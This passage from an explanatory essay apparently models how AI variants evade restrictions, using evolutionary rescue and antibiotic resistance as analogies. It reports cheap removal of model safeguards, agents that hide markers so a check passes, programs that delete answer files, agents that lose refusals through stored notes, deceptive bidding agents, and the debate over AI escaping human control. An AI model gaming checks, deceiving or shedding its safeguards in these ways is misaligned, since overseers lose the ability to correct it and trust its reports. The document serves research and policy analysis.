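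If people re-upload half of the removed models within a month, the host's effective removal rate falls from 20% to 10%, and the stock settles at a higher level of 1,000 models. An archive like Civitai's could make this possible, since it kept copies ready and had software for uploading them in bulk.

| New uploads a month | Share removed each month | Removed models that return | Stock settles at |
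|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 20% | None | 500 |
| 100 | 20% | Half | 1,000 |
| 100 | 40% | None | 250 |
| 50 | 20% | None | 250 |
| 10 | 20% | None | 50 |

These figures are invented, and no host is known to have published its removal rate. Only the number of uploads can be roughly estimated from real data. In the most recent months of the 10a Labs data, makers published about 338 original models without safeguards each month. If uploads continued at that rate and a host removed 20% of the stock each month, the stock would settle at 1,690. Even if the host removed every old model each month, about 338 new ones would be there at the end of the month.

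A host can lower that minimum by checking more often or by screening models before they appear. Closing the accounts of a few prolific redistributors could also reduce uploads. But if another host removes nothing, its stock grows as long as people keep uploading there, so the total across both hosts never levels off.

Use may also fall by less than the stock does. Suppose a prohibited model receives 100 downloads in its first month and 10 in each later month that it survives. If the host removes 20% of these models each month, each model receives an average of 140 downloads. Raising the removal rate to 40% halves the stock but reduces the average only to 115, because most people download the model before the host acts. Blocking half of the models before publication would halve both the stock and the downloads, provided that the makers did not publish them elsewhere.

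## What does evading a restriction cost a variant?

An evading variant can be at a disadvantage where the restriction doesn't apply, where it does, or both. Where it doesn't apply, such as on a host with no ban or on any host before a ban begins, a disadvantage keeps evading variants rare, so few exist when the restriction arrives. Under the restriction, a disadvantage slows the growth of the variants that get through. For example, a variant may get past a host's checks but attract few users because its maker had to give it a vague name.

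In the rescue formula, a disadvantage where the restriction doesn't apply lowers p0, and a disadvantage under the restriction lowers s − r. In the moderate case of the worked example, ten existing copies that grow by 5% a generation give a 64% chance of rescue. If evading the restriction slowed their growth to 2%, the chance would fall to about 34%. If the same disadvantage of three percentage points also applied before the restriction, the population would start with an average of a third of a copy, and the chance would fall to 2%.

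### How a cost keeps evading copies rare

Suppose that before the environment changes, the original type keeps its numbers steady and the evading type leaves fewer offspring by a fraction s_d. From one generation to the next, the evading type's frequency p follows

p(t+1) = (1 − s_d) × p(t) + u.

Selection removes s_d × p(t) and mutation adds u. The frequency stops changing when the two are equal, which happens at

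p0 = u/s_d.

Biologists call this mutation–selection balance. In the moderate case, u is one in a million and the population has 10,000 members. A cost of 1% then leaves one evading copy on average and about an 11% chance of rescue. A cost of 0.1% leaves ten copies on average and about a 64% chance.

These two chances assume that every population starts with exactly the average number of evading copies. But in this example a new evading copy arises only about once every 100 generations, and most lines soon die out. With a cost of 0.1%, roughly nine in ten populations contain no evading copies at a given moment, and the rest contain about 90 on average. Using Tanaka and Wahl's distribution of starting numbers, the chance of rescue is about 9% rather than 64%.

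| Cost before the change | Average number of evading copies | Chance of rescue if every population has the average number | Chance of rescue if the number varies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.1 | 3% | 3% |
| 1% | 1 | 11% | 5% |
| 0.1% | 10 | 64% | 9% |

The average is a better guide when variants that evade restrictions arise often. This is probably true of open AI models, since makers publish hundreds of new variants without safeguards every month.

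Under Orr and Unckless's rule, existing copies matter more than new ones when p0 is greater than u/r. At mutation–selection balance, p0 is u/s_d, so the condition becomes s_d < r. Existing copies therefore matter more whenever evading the restriction lowers a variant's fitness by less than the rate at which the original type declines. In the moderate case, that means any fitness reduction below 5%.

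Populations take time to reach the balance, however. If a population starts with no evading copies, a disadvantage of 0.1% eventually leads to ten copies, but to fewer than one after 100 generations. A disadvantage of 1% leads to about 0.6 copies after 100 generations, so making the disadvantage ten times larger has had little effect by then. Most families of open models are only a few years old. If they behave like these populations, the number of evading variants in a family depends more on how many people have made one than on any disadvantage the variants have.

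### When a larger population is more likely to die out

Tanaka and Wahl found that a larger population can be more likely to die out, also because evading is a disadvantage before the change. If the disadvantage is slight, the evading type can take over a small population by chance, but selection keeps it rare in a larger one.

In their main example, the original type shrinks by 1% a generation after the change, while the evading type grows by 4%. Before the change, the evading type has a cost of 0.1%. One offspring in 100,000 mutates from either type to the other. Their equation then gives these chances of survival:

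| Population size | Chance of survival |
|---|---|
| 100 | 46% |
| 1,000 | 25% |
| 10,000 | 78% |

Nearly half of the populations of 100 already consist entirely of the evading type when the change comes. At 1,000, selection prevents this in most populations, but mutation supplies too few new copies of the evading type to replace those that selection removes. At 10,000, new copies arise often enough that most populations survive. In general, selection starts to outweigh chance at a population size of about 1/s_d, and survival is nearly certain at about 1/u. The risky range lies between these sizes, so it exists only if the cost, s_d, is much larger than the mutation rate, u.

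The effect disappears if we exclude populations in which the evading type had already replaced the original. A population also needs roughly 1/u generations to settle into this pattern, and Tanaka and Wahl doubt that populations of a few hundred would last that long.

AI model families probably don't show this effect. They are young, and people make evading variants deliberately and often, so u is unlikely to be tiny compared with the cost. Users' choices could still leave a small family consisting mostly of evading variants, for example if its only popular version came from a maker who removed the refusals.

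### How resistance outlasts a drug

If resistance to an antibiotic puts bacteria at a disadvantage when the drug is absent, resistance should become rarer when people stop using the drug. Doctors and farmers have tried this, and Spagnolo and Dykhuizen (2026), in *Antibiotic resistance increases evolvability and maximizes opportunities across fitness landscapes*, cite studies in which resistance fell quickly (on Danish pig farms), fell slowly (in Finland) or did not fall at all.

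Their own experiments used *E. coli* with a mutation in the ribosome, the structure that builds a cell's proteins. Streptomycin stopped the original bacteria at 2 to 4 micrograms per millilitre, but the mutants could withstand more than 1,000. In competition with the original strain, the mutants had a fitness of about 0.92, which is 8% lower than the original's. Earlier experiments with similar mutations had found reductions of 11% to 19%.

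The researchers then let the mutants evolve. The evolved strains were 2% to 4% fitter than their resistant ancestors, which suggests that they had regained between a fifth and a half of the fitness they had lost by becoming resistant. They were still resistant, including a strain that had evolved without streptomycin.

Some resistant bacteria had acquired compensatory mutations, which make resistance less harmful to the bacteria without removing it. Stephanie Schrag and Véronique Perrot showed in 1996 how such mutations can make resistance permanent. They replaced the resistance gene with the original, sensitive version in bacteria that had these mutations. In every case the bacteria that kept the resistance gene did better, even without the drug, because the compensatory mutations were harmful in combination with the sensitive gene. A cell that lost its resistance would therefore have been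 at a disadvantage.

Compensation is only part of the explanation, since resistant bacteria in patients often lack it. Spagnolo and Dykhuizen found it only in cultures they moved to fresh flasks every day. In vessels with a steady supply of food, the bacteria instead changed how they absorbed sugar, which also helps sensitive bacteria. The researchers had expected the bacteria to make proteins faster in the presence of streptomycin, but neither group did, even though both regained fitness. A strain can therefore regain fitness without repairing the original damage. By analogy, a variant of an AI model that lost some general ability along with its refusals could still gain users by becoming better at something else, such as writing fiction.

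### Do models lose ability without their safeguards?

The most obvious possible drawback of evading a restriction is damage to an AI model's general ability. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues, 2025) tested Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models, ranging from 0.5 billion to 405 billion parameters, before and after removing their safeguards. The models first answered multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. The questions cover knowledge that could help an attacker but are harmless in themselves, so models rarely refuse them. Removing the safeguards barely changed the scores. On the biology questions, the smallest Llama model answered about 55% correctly and the largest about 85%.

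The researchers also gave the models openly harmful requests. Most of the original models complied with fewer than 5% of them, while versions without safeguards complied with up to 95%. Multiplying the share of correct answers by the share of harmful requests answered gives a rough measure of dangerous ability. The safety gap is the difference in this measure between a model with its safeguards and the same model without them.

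Suppose removing the safeguards raises compliance from 5% to 95%. Multiplying compliance by the share of answers a model knows gives a score that rises from 0.03 to 0.57 for a model that knows 60% of the answers, and from 0.04 to 0.76 for one that knows 80%. The increase is larger for the more knowledgeable model, and the study likewise found larger increases in larger models. This measure may overstate the danger, because a model that can answer a harmless question may not be able to give working instructions for an attack.

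An AI model graded the quality of other models' answers to 100 trivia questions. One general approach to removing safeguards lowered the grades by 10 to 30 percentage points, with smaller losses in larger models. Another approach left the grades almost unchanged, so makers can choose the less damaging one. Models trained on small sets of harmless examples also lost 10 to 30 points, so much of the loss may come from careless fine-tuning rather than from removing safeguards.

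OpenAI found similarly little loss of capability in its own open-weight model, gpt-oss-120b. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) made a version that refused almost no unsafe requests but performed as well as before on tests such as GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) supports this indirectly, finding that changing the refusals in a model's safety training made a negligible difference to its scores on six tests of general ability, including factual knowledge and arithmetic.

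The evidence is less clear for the largest models. Adam Hadley of Tech Against Terrorism writes in CTC Sentinel (2026) that removing safeguards at this scale is uncertain and can reduce performance. But the web article *What is model distillation and why does it matter for AI safety?* quotes an evaluation of Kimi K2.5, a very large Chinese model, in which a version that rarely refused requests "appears to have retained nearly all of its capabilities".

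### Changes that ability tests miss

Tests of general ability can miss changes in a model's judgement. *Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel* (Fafuła, 2026) compared two models with versions whose refusals one well-known maker had removed. Each model received the same information about 60 companies on the Warsaw Stock Exchange and predicted whether their shares would rise or fall over the next week. The study collected 21,600 predictions covering 18 weeks. No model refused any requests, so differences between the original and modified versions had to be side effects of removing the refusals.

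The versions without refusals predicted a rise more often, by 12 percentage points in one family and 7 in the other. They also used fewer words expressing uncertainty. Their stated confidence fell slightly in one family and rose in the other. They followed instructions almost as well as the originals, although one of them named a specific event or price that would change its prediction 85% of the time, down from 95%.

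These changes could matter to someone who relies on the model's advice, but they may not reduce its fitness. None of the models predicted share prices better than chance. Few users would notice a slight increase in optimism, and some might prefer it.

Poor packaging may be a more noticeable problem. One modified model came with an outdated file that garbled the instructions it received. Fafuła had to discard those results and repeat the test with the correct file. An ordinary user might have concluded that the model itself was bad.

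None of these studies measured a fitness cost directly. A loss of 10 points on a trivia test might drive away half of a variant's users or none of them. Researchers could measure the fitness cost by comparing the growth in use of evading and ordinary variants of the same model, published at the same time on a host that allows both, but no such comparison appears to exist. We also can't yet calculate s_d as u/p0, because that formula applies only once the number of evading variants has settled at a steady level, and it is still rising.

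Evading variants may even have an advantage outside a restriction. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (2026) examined requests from a real cybersecurity competition and found that models' refusals also obstruct people defending computer systems. Telling the model that the work was authorised did not reliably help, and may have led to more refusals. A variant that doesn't refuse is a better tool for these users, even though they want nothing harmful. If most users preferred such variants, s_d would be negative, and with no balance to keep evading variants rare, they would spread until something else stopped them.

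### Costs to makers and users

Making an evading variant takes money, computing power and skill. These requirements apply only once and don't make the finished variant less attractive, so they reduce the supply of evading variants, u, without adding to the fitness cost.

Evading a restriction takes little money or labour, and less than it used to. *CTC Sentinel* cites a case in which removing a 70-billion-parameter model's refusals cost less than $200. According to the evaluation, doing the same to the much larger Kimi K2.5 took less than $500 of computing and about ten hours of an expert's time. Automation has since reduced the skill and labour required, as the growth in the number of makers of these variants suggests.

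Adding a harmful ability that the original model lacks is much more expensive. Wallace and colleagues assumed an attacker with technical expertise, specialised data and a computing budget of at least $1 million. They trained gpt-oss further to make it as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity. The resulting model still performed worse than OpenAI's closed model o3 on all but one of the biology tests that OpenAI ran itself, and it scored only a point higher on that one.

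Some costs fall on users every time they run a variant:

- Hardware can be a serious obstacle for very large models. Even at half a byte per parameter, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters needs 1.4 terabytes of memory, far more than a home computer has. People can use the original through a commercial service, but such a service may refuse to offer an evading variant. Automation hasn't removed this cost. *CTC Sentinel* points out that a company in a permissive country could, by offering the variant online.

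- Variants of an old model don't receive the developer's later improvements, so makers have to start again with each release. Automation has made this much easier.

- People who leave a closed model for an evading open one usually give up some ability, because the best open-weight models are still some months behind.

- Legal risk could deter both makers and users, especially companies. No published study appears to have measured how much it does.

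A variant that lost some ability could probably recover it through further training, because fine-tuning is usually meant to improve a model. Wallace and colleagues substantially raised their model's scores on many biology tests, partly because it stopped refusing and partly because it became more capable. But they started from a model that had lost little or no ability. No study here deliberately damaged a model and then tried to repair it, so nobody has shown how much ability would return or whether the refusals would come back with it.

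If repair works, evading variants could remain popular after a restriction ends, much as resistant bacteria can persist after treatment. Schrag and Perrot's stronger result, in which losing resistance became harmful, has no known equivalent in AI. The closest might be an application that a developer has built around one variant and would have to rework to switch back.

### Is evasion nearly free?

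The claim that a variant loses almost nothing by evading a restriction is most convincing for trained refusals. Good methods of removing them cause little or no measurable loss of general ability, and making a variant is cheap. Yet most people still use models that refuse, which may be partly because evasion also brings little advantage. Most users rarely encounter a refusal, and those who do can often get around it without changing models. In tests described in *CTC Sentinel*, 27 models complied with 17% of requests when the user stated a harmful purpose and 42% when the user claimed to be a researcher.

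If a safeguard leaves a model without dangerous knowledge, the maker of a variant would have to put that knowledge back. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* describes careful filtering of training data as currently the hardest safeguard to remove.

Evading licence terms also takes almost no technical work, and the main drawback is the risk of legal action. That risk is probably greatest for a large company with assets to lose and smallest for an anonymous maker, so a licence could restrain commercial use but do little to prevent misuse by individuals.

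The claim is much weaker for removal by a host. Renaming a file is easy, but a hidden file loses the search results and recommendations that would have brought it users. The people who archived Civitai's celebrity models under generic names accepted this loss. A host can limit a model's reach further by removing copies quickly, because each new upload has to attract users again. Harmless variants can stay visible, so makers who mainly want users have a reason to keep their models within the rules.

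Obeying a restriction may put an agent at a greater disadvantage than evading it. An agent that waits for a person's approval finishes later than one that skips this step. Operators who compare set-ups only by speed, without checking how each got its results, would then favour the one that evades the restriction.

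## Do competing agents adapt around restrictions on their own?

Digital organisms are small computer programs that copy themselves, with occasional errors, and compete for computing time. Charles Ofria of Michigan State University was using them to study how populations cope with high mutation rates when he found by accident that a population can get around a restriction even when nobody is trying to defeat it. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) includes his experiment among 32 stories from researchers who evolve computer programs.

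Organisms that performed certain tasks ran their code faster and so copied themselves faster. Ofria wanted to study robustness to harmful mutations without interference from this advantage, so he tried to block every mutation that sped up copying. Whenever a mutation occurred, his system paused, measured how fast the mutant copied itself in a separate test environment, and deleted it if it was faster than its parent.

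Copying speeds stayed level at first and then began to rise. Ofria discovered that the test environment always supplied the same inputs. Some organisms had evolved to stop copying when they received those inputs, so they passed the test and then copied quickly in the normal environment.

Ofria next gave the test environment the same random mix of inputs as the normal one. This helped, but copying speeds kept rising because some organisms began performing the useful tasks at random, only part of the time. An organism that performed a task half the time had a 50% chance of passing the test, and those that passed could copy faster. He finally solved the problem by tracking copying speeds along each line of descent and deleting any organism that would have copied faster than its ancestors.

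None of this required foresight, because the test removed the fast copiers it could detect and the ones it missed outgrew the rest. In the rescue formula, a test that catches half of the evading mutants only halves u, the rate at which they arise, and a large population soon produces more. The evading copies in Ofria's population arose and spread as they would in evolutionary rescue, although this was not a case of rescue because the population was not in decline.

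Lehman and colleagues also describe GenProg, a system that repairs faulty programs by breeding altered versions of them. When its users limited programs' processor time, GenProg produced programs that slept forever and so used almost none. In another test, one program deleted the files containing the correct answers, after which the scoring system gave every program perfect marks. The researchers eventually closed these loopholes. Lehman and colleagues chose their 32 stories from 90 submissions for being surprising, so the collection shows that selection can defeat a check but not how often it does.

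### Experiments that train one system further

Selection requires copying successful variants, but most recent experiments on competing or "self-evolving" language-model agents omit this step. They change one system, or a fixed group of systems, and compare it with its earlier version.

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained two small open-weight models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to write sales pitches, election messages and social media posts that win over an audience. For each of 1,024 products, candidates or news stories, a model wrote two messages, and another AI model playing 20 people chose between them. The researchers then fine-tuned the writing model on the messages that the majority preferred. In a second version, the model also learned to predict the audience's comments.

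They tested the trained models on 1,024 new items and used GPT-4o to look for harmful content. The table shows how often GPT-4o found harmful content before and after the second kind of training.

| Harmful content | Qwen before | Qwen after | Llama before | Llama after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False claims in sales pitches | 0.9% | 1.3% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Disinformation in election messages | 5.7% | 7.2% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
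| Populist rhetoric in election messages | 26.7% | 29.9% | 23.0% | 25.0% |
| Disinformation in social media posts | 1.7% | 4.8% | 7.8% | 5.5% |
| Encouragement of unsafe behaviour in posts | 1.6% | 1.9% | 1.0% | 1.4% |

Nine of the ten rates rose, even though the researchers had told the models to stay truthful. The exception was Llama's rate of disinformation on social media, which fell by more than a quarter while its posts became more popular, so winning over an audience doesn't always require more falsehood. The gains in popularity were modest, at most 7.5 percentage points above an even split against the untrained model. In one test they carried over to human judges, who preferred the trained Llama's sales pitches in 520 of 925 comparisons.

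The competition in this study was between messages. The researchers discarded losing messages but did not copy successful models or remove unsuccessful ones. They also compared the trained models only with the originals. Fine-tuning can accidentally weaken safety training, so some of the change might have appeared even if they had trained on randomly chosen messages.

Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, studied agents that improve themselves by retraining, storing lessons in memory, making tools or reorganising their work. One coding agent, built on a 480-billion-parameter model, spent three rounds fixing ordinary software bugs and wrote down the strategies that worked. It had refused 99.4% of requests for harmful code beforehand. With the strategies added to its instructions, it refused 54.4%, and the share of attacks that succeeded rose from 0.6% to 20.6%.

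This is strong evidence that a restriction can weaken without anyone trying to weaken it. The agent's parameters had not changed, so deleting the notes should bring the refusals back. But the study only compared the agent with and without its notes, and any long addition to its instructions might have had a similar effect.

Shao and colleagues also gave seven leading models invented records of past cases in sales, customer service, medicine and finance. In more than 60% of the test cases, models including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro took the action that had earned the best feedback before, against the interests of the user or the business. In one medical case, the agent told a person who had been shot to breathe deeply. Repeating successful actions resembles selection, but this happened within single agents that left no copies.

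### Can a closed society of agents stay safe?

Moltbook is a social network for AI agents. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Devil Behind Moltbook*, argue that a society of agents that learns only from itself cannot keep improving and stay safe. Suppose the agents produce N examples and then train on them. A behaviour with probability p is missing from all N examples with probability

(1 − p)^N.

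If a safe response appears on average once in every 1,000 examples and the agents train on 500, it will be missing from those 500 about 61% of the time, and training will then do nothing to preserve it. Wang and colleagues assume that behaviours missing from the training data tend to become rarer, and conclude that safety typically declines.

The paper's mathematics shows that agents without outside contact cannot gain information about human safety standards, though they could keep what they have. This is a weaker claim than the subtitle, which describes safety as "always vanishing". The decline depends on the added assumption, and the same sampling process would lose rare unsafe behaviours too. The argument doesn't cover agents that receive corrections from users or developers.

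To test it, the researchers ran two systems built on Qwen3-8B for 20 rounds. In the first, one agent wrote questions, another answered them, and the researchers retrained both on the results. In the second, agents discussed topics and stored summaries. After each round, the researchers tried a standard attack using 50 harmful requests. The harmfulness of the retrained system's responses rose from 3.6 to 4.1 on a scale from 1 (harmless) to 5. The system with stored summaries lost its resistance to attack more slowly, but its truthfulness fell faster.

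The starting score of 3.6 suggests that the model's safeguards were already weak against this attack. No comparison group received outside feedback, so the experiment doesn't show that isolation caused the decline. The paper's examples from Moltbook itself, such as agents joining an invented religion, are anecdotes. Safer and less safe agents did not leave different numbers of copies in any of these cases.

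### Agents that bid against each other

In *Evolving Deception*, Ying, Dai and colleagues (2026) had two agents bid against each other for a contract, each with a private description of what it could deliver. A client agent chose the winner from their public statements alone, and an auditor that could see everything counted the false claims. The study used six models and 50 contracts. After a session, an agent reviewed what had happened and rewrote its own instructions once.

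When its instructions did not mention deception, GPT-5 won 6% of contracts before the rewrite and 48% after it. The share of its turns containing a deceptive claim rose from 64% to 78%. The rewrite made an existing behavior more frequent, since GPT-5 had made at least one false claim in 94% of its sessions before the rewrite.

The researchers also told some agents to favour honest strategies when rewriting their instructions. Gemini 2.5 Pro then won every contract, although about 40% of its turns still contained a deceptive claim. Honest strategies did worse in nine unfamiliar scenarios, where Alibaba's Qwen model won 67% of contests with an honesty-guided strategy and all of them with a deception-guided one.

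Ying and colleagues call deception an evolutionarily stable strategy, which means that once nearly all agents use it, a rare alternative cannot spread. Their experiment can't establish this because it had no population in which a few honest agents could have multiplied or died out, and each agent changed only once.

### Experiments in which success leads to copying

*LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (2026) includes the missing step. Its agents earn money by answering arithmetic problems, and they differ in their system prompts, the standing instructions given to a model. When the market removes an agent, its replacement gets an altered copy of the prompt of an agent picked at random from the five most profitable.

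In a comparison group without selection, the parent comes at random from the whole population. This group is needed because the process that alters the prompts may push them all in one direction, perhaps towards longer or bolder instructions, which would change behaviour over the generations even if success made no difference.

The paper reports that some traits changed together because they shared an underlying mechanism, and warns that such links may be hard to anticipate. An operator who selects for speed could therefore get agents that skip a required approval. If 1% of the agents skip the approval at first, and those agents leave 10% more copies per round than the others, they make up 6% of the agents after 20 rounds and 54% after 50.

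The survey *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes the same danger and points out that testing agents individually for safety cannot reveal it. At the start of the example, 99 of every 100 agents would pass such a test. The example's figures are invented, though, and no experiment cited here has measured how quickly agents that break a safety rule spread.

Simulated agents can also change their behaviour without evolving. In *The Yerkes-Dodson Curve for AI Agents* (2026), attacks made up 9–14% of actions when agents had to compete to survive under moderate pressure. The attacks disappeared when every agent survived but only some could reproduce. The paper attributes all of this behaviour to what the underlying model had learned in training. The agents responded to the new rules immediately, so a change in the attack rate is not by itself evidence of selection.

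*Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025) calculated how a population would change if agents copied more successful types, but didn't have agents do the copying. The population started with equal shares of cooperative agents, deceptive agents and agents that simply maximised their payoff, all built on the model Kimi-K2. They played games by writing programs that could read each other's code. In the calculation, types that earn more than average become more common. In a simple version, a type that makes up a third of the population and earns 20% more than average would make up 40% of the next generation. In one game, Coin Game, the payoff maximisers came to dominate. Deceptive agents therefore don't always win, and the result depends on what a game rewards.

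The closest modern counterpart to Ofria's experiment is *Darwin Godel Machine* (2025), a system that keeps an archive of coding agents. It picks an agent, has an AI model rewrite the agent's code and tests the new version, which can later be rewritten in the same way. One run aimed to stop agents from falsely claiming that they had used a tool. The test detected false claims by looking for certain markers in the agent's records. One descendant scored highly without fixing the problem, because its code no longer recorded the markers, despite instructions not to change them.

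The agents cheated in this way more often when they could see the code that checked them. Another version in the same archive reduced the false claims without cheating, so selection did not have to favour cheating. Because an AI model proposed each change, a single rewrite could defeat the test, whereas Ofria's organisms depended on random mutations.

| Study | What changed | Did successful variants leave more copies? | Comparison |
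|---|---|---|---|
| Ofria's organisms, in Lehman and colleagues | Programs that copied themselves with errors | Yes | The population before and after each new test |
| El and Zou | One model, retrained on winning messages | No | The untrained model |
| Shao and colleagues | One agent's parameters, memory, tools or workflow | No | The same agent beforehand |
| Wang and colleagues | A fixed group of agents | No | Earlier rounds |
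| Ying and colleagues | An agent's instructions, rewritten once | No | The same agent beforehand |
| *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* | Prompts, copied with alterations | Yes | Parents picked at random |
| *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* | The shares of three types of agent | Only in a calculation | The types against one another |
| *Darwin Godel Machine* | The code of agents in an archive | Yes | Other versions in the archive |

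### Breeding or natural selection?

Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher, argued in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) that competition will subject AI systems to natural selection. He expects companies and governments to adopt the most effective agents to beat their rivals, and he expects those agents to be deceptive, seek power and have weak moral constraints.

In *The Selfish Machine?*, the philosophers Boudry and Friederich answer that selection typically produces selfishness when it is blind, but not when people control reproduction. They call a population under such control domesticated. Dogs vary, inherit traits and differ in how many offspring they leave, just as wild animals do, yet people have made many breeds docile by preventing aggressive dogs from reproducing. Competition can also favour safety. Flying became safer over decades of competition between airlines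 because passengers and regulators demanded it. Boudry and Friederich add that domesticated populations can still be dangerous, since people breed fighting dogs and could breed AI systems for war.

In April 2026 the biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels discussed the subject in PNAS, the journal of the US National Academy of Sciences. In their abstract, reproduced by The Living Library, they distinguish "breeder" scenarios, in which people set the selection criteria and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises in an open environment. They expect ecosystem scenarios to produce cheating, parasitism and deception.

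*AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, a summary from Szathmáry's institute, the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, presents the researchers' main argument about restrictions. They argue that imperfect control over AI reproduction will select most strongly for traits that help a system escape that control, as antibiotics select for resistance. They also think AI differs from livestock, because farmers bred animals for traits that did not make them harder to control, while developers select AI systems for cognitive ability, which might make them harder to control. They therefore want human control over AI reproduction to be central and "absolute and complete".

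A harsh but imperfect control can select for evasion much more strongly than a mild one. Suppose a control removes 90% of ordinary agents each month but only 50% of those with an evading trait. The evaders are then five times as likely to survive the month. If the control removed 10% and 5% instead, they would be only about 6% more likely to survive.

But a control that selects for evasion can still succeed. In the moderate case of the worked example, a population that starts without evading copies nearly always dies out. The argument is strongest for large populations that already contain many variants, such as open-weight models without safeguards, and weaker for a new kind of agent that exists in only a few versions.

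### Boudry's objection and the authors' answer

Boudry replied in a letter to PNAS and at greater length in an essay. He accepts in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* that imperfect control would select for escape if AI systems were reproducing on their own. But he denies that they are close to doing so, because people still decide which systems to copy. In the Quillette version of the essay, *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026), he writes, "Everything depends on the selection pressures and on who controls reproduction."

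Müller and his co-authors had pointed out that nobody centrally controls open-weight models, and that many users, hobbyists and competitors influence which variants succeed. Boudry compares these people to medieval farmers, who bred crops and dogs for their own purposes. Because their aims differ so much, one dangerous type should be less likely to take over everywhere. If criminals choose models that are good at attacks, the harm comes from what the criminals want. He treats the Darwin Gödel Machine as breeding too, because its designers chose the coding tests that determine which agents become parents.

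He also says that to show deception has evolved, one would have to show that deceptive agents outcompete honest ones over many generations and pass the trait on. He argues that developers currently select against deception by retraining models that deceive.

Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) respond in *Reply to Boudry* that breeding can go wrong even under human control. People can judge a complex AI system only by its behaviour, and testing may miss rare but catastrophic failures. For example, if a system fails once in 10,000 tasks, 1,000 tests have a 90% chance of showing no failures. A million uses of that system would produce about 100 failures.

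They also cite experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without explicit instructions or by exploiting weaknesses in other computers. They don't claim that this ability evolved, but they think it could allow uncontrolled evolution to begin. Because the damage might be irreversible, they want regulation before the danger is certain.

Boudry answers in *What Does AI Want?* that breeders judged animals by behaviour and appearance for thousands of years without understanding genetics. He thinks precaution causes harm too, such as the deaths from air pollution that nuclear power could have prevented. He also argues that AI deception differs from deception in nature because a deployed model's future copies don't depend on how well it deceives anyone. Both sides support a ban on releasing self-replicating agents.

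His claim about copies fits most of the experiments above, where nobody copied the successful agents, but it wouldn't fit a company that copied whichever agents won the most contracts. If agents won contracts by making false claims, as they sometimes did in the bidding experiment, deception would affect how many copies the company made of them.

### Can breeders lose a restriction without noticing?

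The experiments support Boudry's view of present AI systems better than the view that these systems are already evolving out of control. Boudry asks for evidence that deceptive language-model agents displace honest ones over generations of copying, and none of the experiments shows this. People also set the goals in every experiment and, in most, decided which systems to keep.

But a restriction can fail without selfish or independent agents. Ofria decided which organisms to delete, and the designers of the Darwin Gödel Machine chose its tests. In both cases, variants appeared that passed the test but defeated its purpose. Boudry and Friederich mention that Darwin called breeding without a deliberate aim "unconscious selection". An operator who copies the fastest agents is a breeder in their sense, and can still breed out the approval step without noticing. People who control copying can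 protect a restriction only if they can tell which agents obey it before copying them.

There is good evidence from biology and from Ofria's organisms that imperfect control favours escape. No experiment has properly tested this with language-model agents, but researchers could extend the market simulation to do so. They could put three populations under the same restriction, such as a rule that agents need approval before spending money. In the first population, they would copy the most profitable agents, and in the second, randomly chosen ones. In the third, they would remove any agents that an imperfect check caught breaking the rule, then copy the most profitable of those left.

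If violations became more common in the first population than in the second, selection for profit would be weakening the restriction. If agents in the third increasingly broke the rule in ways that the check missed, the imperfect check would be selecting for agents that evade it. The researchers would need to monitor all three populations independently of the check, because its results would make the third look safe.

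### Thresholds for evolvable systems

Regulators who accept the distinction between breeding and open selection still need to know when a system has moved from one to the other. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, propose that they assess five properties:

- whether the system can copy itself or start new instances without a person;
- whether prompts, memories, tools, code or altered parameters persist from one version to the next;
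- whether it has ways of producing variation, such as fine-tuning, merging or rewriting its own code;
- whether rewards, test scores, sales or the need to avoid detection favour some versions over others;
- whether it can act through browsers, cloud computers, robots or other outside systems.

Open-weight models already have inheritance, variation and selection, as the earlier evidence on their family trees and downloads shows. Many can also act on outside systems when someone builds an agent around them. The main property they lack is the ability to copy themselves, since people do the copying. The assessment would therefore place a large part of the open-model population one property short of a complete evolutionary loop.

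Rana and Singh also want developers of high-impact agents to keep records of descent for prompts, memories, tools and models. Similarly, Ofria finally detected the gradual change by comparing organisms with their ancestors, after testing each mutant once had failed twice. Records of descent for AI agents could show when a required approval disappeared from a line of agents, if they covered behaviour as well as files.

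Their proposed conditions for release include barring the agent from carrying out deployments unsupervised or acquiring cloud computing on its own, and ensuring that someone can revoke agent variants. They also call for isolated running environments, independent logs of risky actions, and shutdown tests planned in advance. Most of these are pass-or-fail rules. The conditions don't set limits on the amount of copying or variation, so they only partly provide the measurable thresholds that Rana and Singh ask for.

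Rescue theory suggests one such number, the average number of further copies that each agent starts without a person deciding to. If this average stays below one, every line of self-copying agents eventually dies out, but if it rises above one, some lines can grow indefinitely. A regulator could estimate it from logs of new instances, but it would not include copies that operators make by hand. Agents copied by hand could still spread widely and lose a restriction as they spread.

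## Which restrictions are hardest to adapt around?

Six years after penicillin came into use, most samples of *Staphylococcus aureus* from British hospitals were resistant to it. Most human vaccines, by contrast, still protect people decades after their introduction, and vaccination eradicated smallpox. Drugs and vaccines both put microbes under strong pressure to evolve resistance. *Why does drug resistance readily evolve but vaccine resistance does not?* (Kennedy and Read, 2017) attributes the difference to vaccines acting early and attacking a microbe at many points at once.

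Influenza and herpes viruses became resistant to drugs within a few years of the drugs' approval, while several bacteria have never become resistant to the vaccines against them. These cases are evidence against the simpler explanation that resistance to drugs is more common than resistance to vaccines because doctors mostly use drugs against bacteria and vaccines against viruses, and bacteria adapt more easily.

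### Acting before the population grows

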